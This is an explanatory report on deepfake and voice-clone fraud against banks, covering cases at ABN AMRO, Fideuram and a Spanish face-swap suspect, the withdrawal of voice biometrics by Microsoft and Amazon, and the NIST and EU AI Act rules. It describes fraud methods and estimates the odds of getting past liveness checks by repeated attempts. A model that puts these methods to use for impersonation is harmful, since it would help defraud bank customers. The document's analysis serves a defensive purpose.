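The following year, a man in Amsterdam opened 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Unlike the crime the minister had discussed, this one involved opening new accounts rather than breaking into existing ones.

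Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), written during the trial, outlines the method. The bank asked applicants for a photo ID and a selfie, and the man submitted doctored images of his own face. He took some of the identity documents from social media and got others by advertising a flat and asking interested people for a copy of their ID. A new customer has no template on file, so the bank could compare the selfie only with an ID that the applicant had also supplied.

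A court ordered a man who had opened 47 ABN Amro accounts with deepfake photos of victims to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is less than €300 per account, but it probably understates the harm, because some of the accounts were used in bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff (Drimble, *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers*, 2026). Criminals who persuade someone to transfer money need an account to receive it, preferably one in a stranger's name.

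Spanish police arrested another suspect in August 2026. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks, using face-swapping software and forged documents. He wanted digital certificates, which let the holder sign legally recognised documents online. The software failed briefly and showed his real face to the camera. SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded, so the case does not show how well live face swaps work.

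### €95 million and no biometric check

The Italian private bank Fideuram lost far more than ABN AMRO did, and the criminals did not have to fool any recognition software. The fraud took place in February 2026, and the newspaper Corriere della Sera revealed it on 25 September.

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) gives Corriere's reconstruction of a fraud against the bank Fideuram. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an international deal and hinted that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly. Then a man who sounded like a senior lawyer the chairman knew personally phoned him. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the chairman told his finance director to make the transfers.

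*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports transfers of €95 million and cites sources who said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The bank later recovered about €53 million, and some €36 million was still missing. These two sums fall about €6 million short of the total, so at least one of them is probably imprecise.

Neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a biometric check. The chairman judged the voice by ear, and the message and emails gave him more reason to believe it. A more accurate voice verifier on Fideuram's customer line would not have helped, because the call never went through one. Calling the lawyer back on a known number might well have exposed the fraud.

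The trade press still reported the case alongside attacks on biometric systems. In October, McConvey's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (2026) reported the loss together with a warning from the company identifAI. The case is strong evidence that a cloned voice can help deceive an experienced banker, but it doesn't show whether biometric authentication works.

Two other well-known cases belong in the same group. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent £20 million to criminals after a deepfake video call in 2024, according to ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*. Reuters reports that fraudsters in Italy imitated a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered.

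### Why criminals would choose a clone over patterned glasses

The criminals in these cases reportedly used animated photographs, edited selfies, printed masks, face swaps and cloned voices. None is reported to have worn glasses with an optimised pattern or added a computed disturbance to their speech. These cases are only a selection, so other criminals may have tried. Still, the pattern is consistent with the experiments, since the simpler methods are much easier to carry out.

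A pattern or disturbance optimised for one system may fail against another, but a photograph of the customer is still useful after the bank changes its software. The Shanghai group used one method on several kinds of app, and the man in Amsterdam used his method dozens of times at the same bank.

An attacker who wears patterned glasses still shows the camera most of his face, so a bank that keeps the picture has a photograph of him. The Spanish suspect instead used software that hid his face until it failed, which helped to expose him.

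Injection also avoids the distortion that weakens printed patterns and played-back sound. A cloned voice, unlike an optimised disturbance, can deceive people as well as machines. The same recording might get a criminal past a voice login and persuade a relative to send money.

The likely reward matters too. Cox and Vahl mostly saw balances and transactions, while Fideuram's chairman could start a €95 million payment with one instruction. Lloyds told Motherboard that synthetic voices were less attractive to fraudsters than much more common methods. The bank had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible.

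### Why some failures may go unrecorded

A biometric system logs an accepted impostor as a successful login and a rejected one as a failed match, which bad light or a sore throat could also cause. Someone who avoids a watch list by wearing patterned glasses leaves even less evidence, because the camera records another face that matched nobody on the list.

Investigators often discover these attacks through something other than the recognition system. In Shanghai, prosecutors found the face fraud while investigating the fake invoices, after the group had been operating for years. In Wenzhou, surveillance cameras recorded the employees with their masks. The documented cases therefore overrepresent attackers who made a mistake or whose later crimes attracted attention.

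This weakens the banks' assurances. After the tests, Lloyds said it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud its customers, and Santander told Vahl it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. These statements are some evidence that such fraud was rare, since many unexplained losses would have been hard to miss. But a bank can count only the cases it recognises. Vladimiro Sassone, a security researcher at the University of Southampton, asked in the BBC report how a customer could prove that a mimic or a program had used the account, especially if the bank insisted its system was perfect.

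Companies also lack shared terms for what they do detect. One may record a face swap as a deepfake and another as a stolen identity, so nobody can add up their figures. In September 2026, the identity-checking company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo proposed a common classification of selfie fraud, as Singal reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (2026).

### What the fraud statistics count

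Many of the published figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) repeats a finding by Entrust, which sells identity checks, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. A detection is an attack that the company noticed, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks got past its checks or how much money anyone lost.

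The 165% rise in detections also does not mean that attacks rose by 165%. Suppose a company's detector improves from catching 40% of deepfakes to catching 80%, and the company carries out 32.5% more checks than the year before. Detections then rise by 165% even if deepfakes make up the same share of checks. The real increase may be large, but we cannot tell from the percentage alone.

Another popular figure comes from Starling Bank, which surveyed 3,010 British adults in August 2024. Finextra's *Starling warns of rise in voice cloning scams* reports that 28% said a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. The sample is large enough to keep random error below two percentage points, but the figure is less reliable than that suggests because respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was cloned. Some may have counted ordinary scam calls, and others may have heard a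 clone without realising it.

Starling published the survey to promote a campaign in which families agree on a secret phrase, so it gained publicity from a high number. The survey asked about criminals who imitate friends and relatives, so its 28% is not an estimate of how often cloned voices get past a bank's voice login. People who were targeted also did not necessarily lose money.

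## How have banks, providers and standards bodies responded?

Microsoft and Amazon have stopped offering voice verification through their cloud services, and NIST now prohibits it for logins to US government services. Banks have been slower to give it up, and at least one US credit union chose it in 2025. NIST still allows face recognition, but only with a physical device and a liveness check.

### Microsoft and Amazon close their services

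Microsoft retired speaker recognition in Azure, its cloud platform, on 30 September 2025, and removed the feature from its programming tools that November. It gave no reason in its notice to customers. Microsoft kept its other speech features, including text-to-speech.

Researchers had fooled Microsoft's Azure service in published attacks. Microsoft recommended the service for verifying call-centre customers, but already warned in its documentation that it was not meant to determine whether a voice came from a live person, a recording or an imitation. A bank that used it therefore needed a separate spoof detector.

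Amazon launched Voice ID in 2021 as an optional part of Amazon Connect, its call-centre software. It closed Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. The announcement in the *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives no reason beyond "careful consideration".

Voice ID had a spoof detector by the end. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the service made a template from 30 seconds of a customer's speech and by default needed ten seconds to check a later call. It could also compare callers with a watchlist of known fraudsters and score the risk that a voice was recorded or synthetic. But it returned this score only if the call centre had switched on fraud detection, so a centre that used speaker authentication alone got no warning about clones.

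Companies leaving Voice ID could not copy their templates to another supplier, because each model computes different numbers. AWS recommended Pindrop and said callers would have to enrol again. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports instead that companies could transfer enrolment data through another Amazon feature. Phonexia, a rival supplier, offers to make new templates from calls a company has already recorded, so customers don't have to enrol again. But if a fraudster's call is on file under a customer's name, the new template may be of the fraudster's voice.

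Amazon also suggested sending callers a one-time PIN by text message, but NIST places extra restrictions on codes sent over the telephone network. NIST also does not count any code that a user types in as resistant to phishing, because a fake website can pass the code on to the real one. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) told organisations to prepare for the end of its text-message and "voice authentication" checks and to adopt passkeys, which are login keys kept on a user's device. Microsoft uses "voice authentication" to mean a phone call to the user, not voice recognition.

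### What happened to Nuance Gatekeeper?

Nuance, which supplied Centrelink's voice tool, had 80% to 90% of the market for call-centre voice biometrics when Microsoft bought it in 2022, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025). The future of Nuance's product, Gatekeeper, is much less clear than that of the Azure service. Matt Smallman, a consultant interviewed by Mitchell, suggested that Gatekeeper had not officially been on sale since July 2024. Companies were still buying and using it, however, and Microsoft had set no end date. Smallman was 95% sure that within five years it would either be gone or look very different.

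Later accounts conflict. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* advertises a replacement and says that Microsoft's support ends in December 2025 for the cloud version and in June 2026 for the on-premises version. CX Today's *Nuance to Stop Supporting On-Premise Contact Centers* connects those dates with Nuance's call-centre speech products but does not name Gatekeeper. In November 2026, Phonexia was also advertising a replacement and had good reason to mention an end date, but it cited only analysts' doubts about the product's future. Resemble AI may have applied the dates for related products to Gatekeeper. Microsoft seems more likely to be letting Gatekeeper decline than to have formally discontinued it.

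### Why did the cloud companies leave?

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has publicly linked its withdrawal to attacks, and outside consultants have given mainly commercial explanations. Google also left the market, removing its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. Mitchell describes voice biometrics as a marginal business for all three companies. Each customer needs a lot of expert help with setup, which does not suit a company that sells standard cloud services. Simon Marchand, another consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon lacked the expertise and had invested too little.

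Smallman thought cloned voices had played an indirect part in Amazon's and Google's decisions to leave. He argued that as synthetic speech became harder to detect, a break-in posed a growing risk to their reputations, which made it easier for them to leave. This is an outsider's view of their motives. He also said both companies' products lacked the fraud watchlists and synthetic speech detection that large banks need, but the documentation for Amazon's Voice ID describes both features. He may have meant that they weren't good enough.

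Some specialist suppliers are still growing. Biometric Update reported in June 2025 that Pindrop had recently passed $100 million in revenue, helped by demand for voice authentication and deepfake detection. This suggests that companies still want such systems, but it does not show that the systems are secure, since companies also buy detectors because they fear cloned voices.

### What have banks done?

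No public register lists the banks that use voice login, so it is hard to say how many have dropped it. But Amazon's closure of Voice ID forced every company that used it to choose between a new supplier and a different kind of check.

Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose Illuma's voice authentication platform in 2025. Illuma says members will be able to access their accounts with just their voice. If that is accurate, an attacker might need only a good clone of a member's voice to access that member's account.

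British banks mostly defended their voice checks after journalists got past them. In Italy, a month after the Fideuram fraud came to light, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) examined how secure voice recognition is. The banks responded by explaining their countermeasures against cloned voices, which suggests that they see cloning as a manageable risk.

Suppliers are also extending their checks beyond the login. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added tools that check continuously for fraud and automated agents during calls. A continuous check can catch a caller who switches to a cloned voice partway through, which a check at the start would miss, and it has more speech to analyse.

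However, every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a detector judges each ten seconds of speech separately and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips. A customer who speaks for five minutes is checked 30 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A supplier can reduce this risk by combining the scores over the whole call, but the system then takes longer to react.

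### Should a voiceprint authenticate anyone?

OpenAI was one of the first large AI companies to tell banks to stop using voice authentication. Mitchell reports that in April 2024, before the planned release of its own voice-cloning tool, it advised businesses to take steps such as "phasing out voice-based authentication". In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers, and called the practice crazy. He said AI had defeated most of the ways people prove who they are, apart from passwords. *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) similarly argues that cloning poses a significant risk to voice authentication in finance and public services.

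Altman's point about large transfers is much stronger than his wider claim, which goes too far because a cloned voice does not give an attacker the secret key on a customer's phone.

Others think voice is still useful as one signal among several. Mitchell argues that it will always be powerful as part of multi-factor authentication, and that suppliers are keeping up by looking for traces of cloning. Smallman mainly regrets that phone companies do not give businesses data about the caller's device, because he thinks such data could greatly improve call security.

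A bank that drops voice authentication also has to replace it. In KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, plays down the worry about cloning and says that criminals can already get people's Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers and addresses. If a bank goes back to asking for such details, a fraudster who has bought them does not need to clone a voice. Mitchell adds that criminals can use a synthetic voice to pose as bank staff and trick customers into revealing credentials, which threatens passwords and security answers far more than biometrics.

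One can estimate how much a voice match is worth as a signal. A match multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by

P(match | genuine caller) / P(match | impostor)

The table is based on an assumed 97% acceptance rate for genuine callers and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. It also uses results from Hong and colleagues, whose verifier accepted 43% to 83% of cloned voices at that false match rate.

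| What the impostor uses | Share of impostors accepted | Factor by which a match raises the odds |
|---|---|---|
| His own voice | 0.01% | 9,700 |
| A cloned voice, no spoof detector | 43–83% | 1.2–2.3 |
| A cloned voice, with a detector that stops 90% of clones | 4.3–8.3% | 12–23 |

Without a spoof detector, a voice match gives the bank almost no evidence that the caller is not a clone. With a good detector, a match is useful evidence, though hundreds of times weaker than the evidence that the caller is not an ordinary stranger. The last row is optimistic because it ignores genuine callers whom the detector rejects, and because many detectors catch far fewer clones made with programs they were not trained on.

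A factor of 12 may help a bank decide whether to ask another question, but it is a poor basis for releasing a large sum. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Altman objects to relying on a voiceprint to authorise a payment, and Mitchell recommends voice only in combination with other checks. Security then depends on how strong those other checks are. At Lloyds, the other check was a date of birth, which an attacker can often find online.

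### What NIST requires

The final version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in 2025, sets the rules on biometric authentication for US government services. Its authentication section applies to people who log in over a network, not to doors or border gates. Other organisations, including banks, can follow it voluntarily.

| Subject | What NIST requires | What NIST recommends |
|---|---|---|
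| Biometrics on their own | Prohibited; the user must also have a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key | |
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or lower for every demographic group | |
| Voice | Prohibited | |
| Liveness | A check for face recognition | A check for fingerprints and irises; fewer than 7% of impostor attacks accepted in tests |
| Injection, comparison on the user's device | | A check of the sensor and device |
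| Injection, comparison on a server | Authentication of the sensor or device before capture, and a protected channel | Comparison on the user's device instead |

The service must also offer every user a non-biometric alternative. Liveness checks make it harder to use a copied face or fingerprint, but NIST points out that the service must then trust the sensor to run the check properly.

A service must meet the required false match rate for both sexes and for different skin tones wherever these affect accuracy. NIST does not let a service set a separate threshold for each group, so the service must choose one strict enough for the group with the most false matches. This makes the check stricter than necessary for everyone else.

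NIST's rule on voice allows no exceptions: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It appears in the passage on presentation attacks, which suggests that NIST was worried about recordings and cloned voices. Combining a voice check with a phone or a spoof detector would still break the rule, so NIST's position is stricter than Mitchell's.

NIST made its rules on liveness stricter during drafting. In comments on the August 2024 draft, FaceTec, which sells face verification software, objected that NIST only recommended a liveness check for logins and set the target for accepted attacks at 15%. FaceTec wanted a compulsory check and a target of zero. The final text makes the check compulsory for faces and lowers the target to 7%. But it only recommends that services test for presentation attacks according to the ISO standard, which the draft had required.

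Even 7% is fairly high for an attacker who can keep trying. NIST allows five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets its requirements. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. The system must switch off biometric login after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with a liveness check.

If each attempt with a mask has a 7% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in within ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Success is almost certain within 100 attempts, which could take as little as 45 minutes plus the time for the attempts themselves. This overstates the risk, because a mask that fails ten times will probably keep failing. The attacker also needs the victim's phone or security key, which is the main protection in NIST's scheme. Agencies can set lower limits on attempts, and these figures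 are a reason to do so.

NIST also requires the face check for a login to be separate from the one that unlocks the phone, so a thief who snatches an unlocked phone must still pass another check. The user must take a deliberate step, such as tapping a button, because the phone's camera may capture their face while they are doing something else.

The rules on injection are less demanding than those on liveness. When the phone compares the faces itself, NIST only recommends checking the sensor and the device, for example through signed statements from the phone, but when a server compares them, NIST requires authentication of the sensor or device. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an outside body that now certifies services against the new version, has published its criteria, so private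 companies can show that they comply.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour or outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no maximum success rate for such attacks, whereas NIST gives a numerical target for presentation attacks.

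These duties do not yet apply to biometric systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Biometric Update reported that EU negotiators provisionally agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Under that agreement, the duties would apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027.

Even then, the Act's high-risk biometric category does not cover ordinary face or voice login. The category includes remote biometric identification, such as a street camera that checks faces against a watch list, but exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Act's duty to resist adversarial examples therefore mainly concerns systems that attackers would want to evade, such as police cameras, and not banking apps, where they would try to impersonate a customer. EU rules on payments and data protection still apply to a bank's login.

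A call centre that also checks callers against a list of known fraudsters, as Voice ID could, is less clearly exempt, because that check is a one-to-many search to find out whether the caller is someone other than they claim to be.
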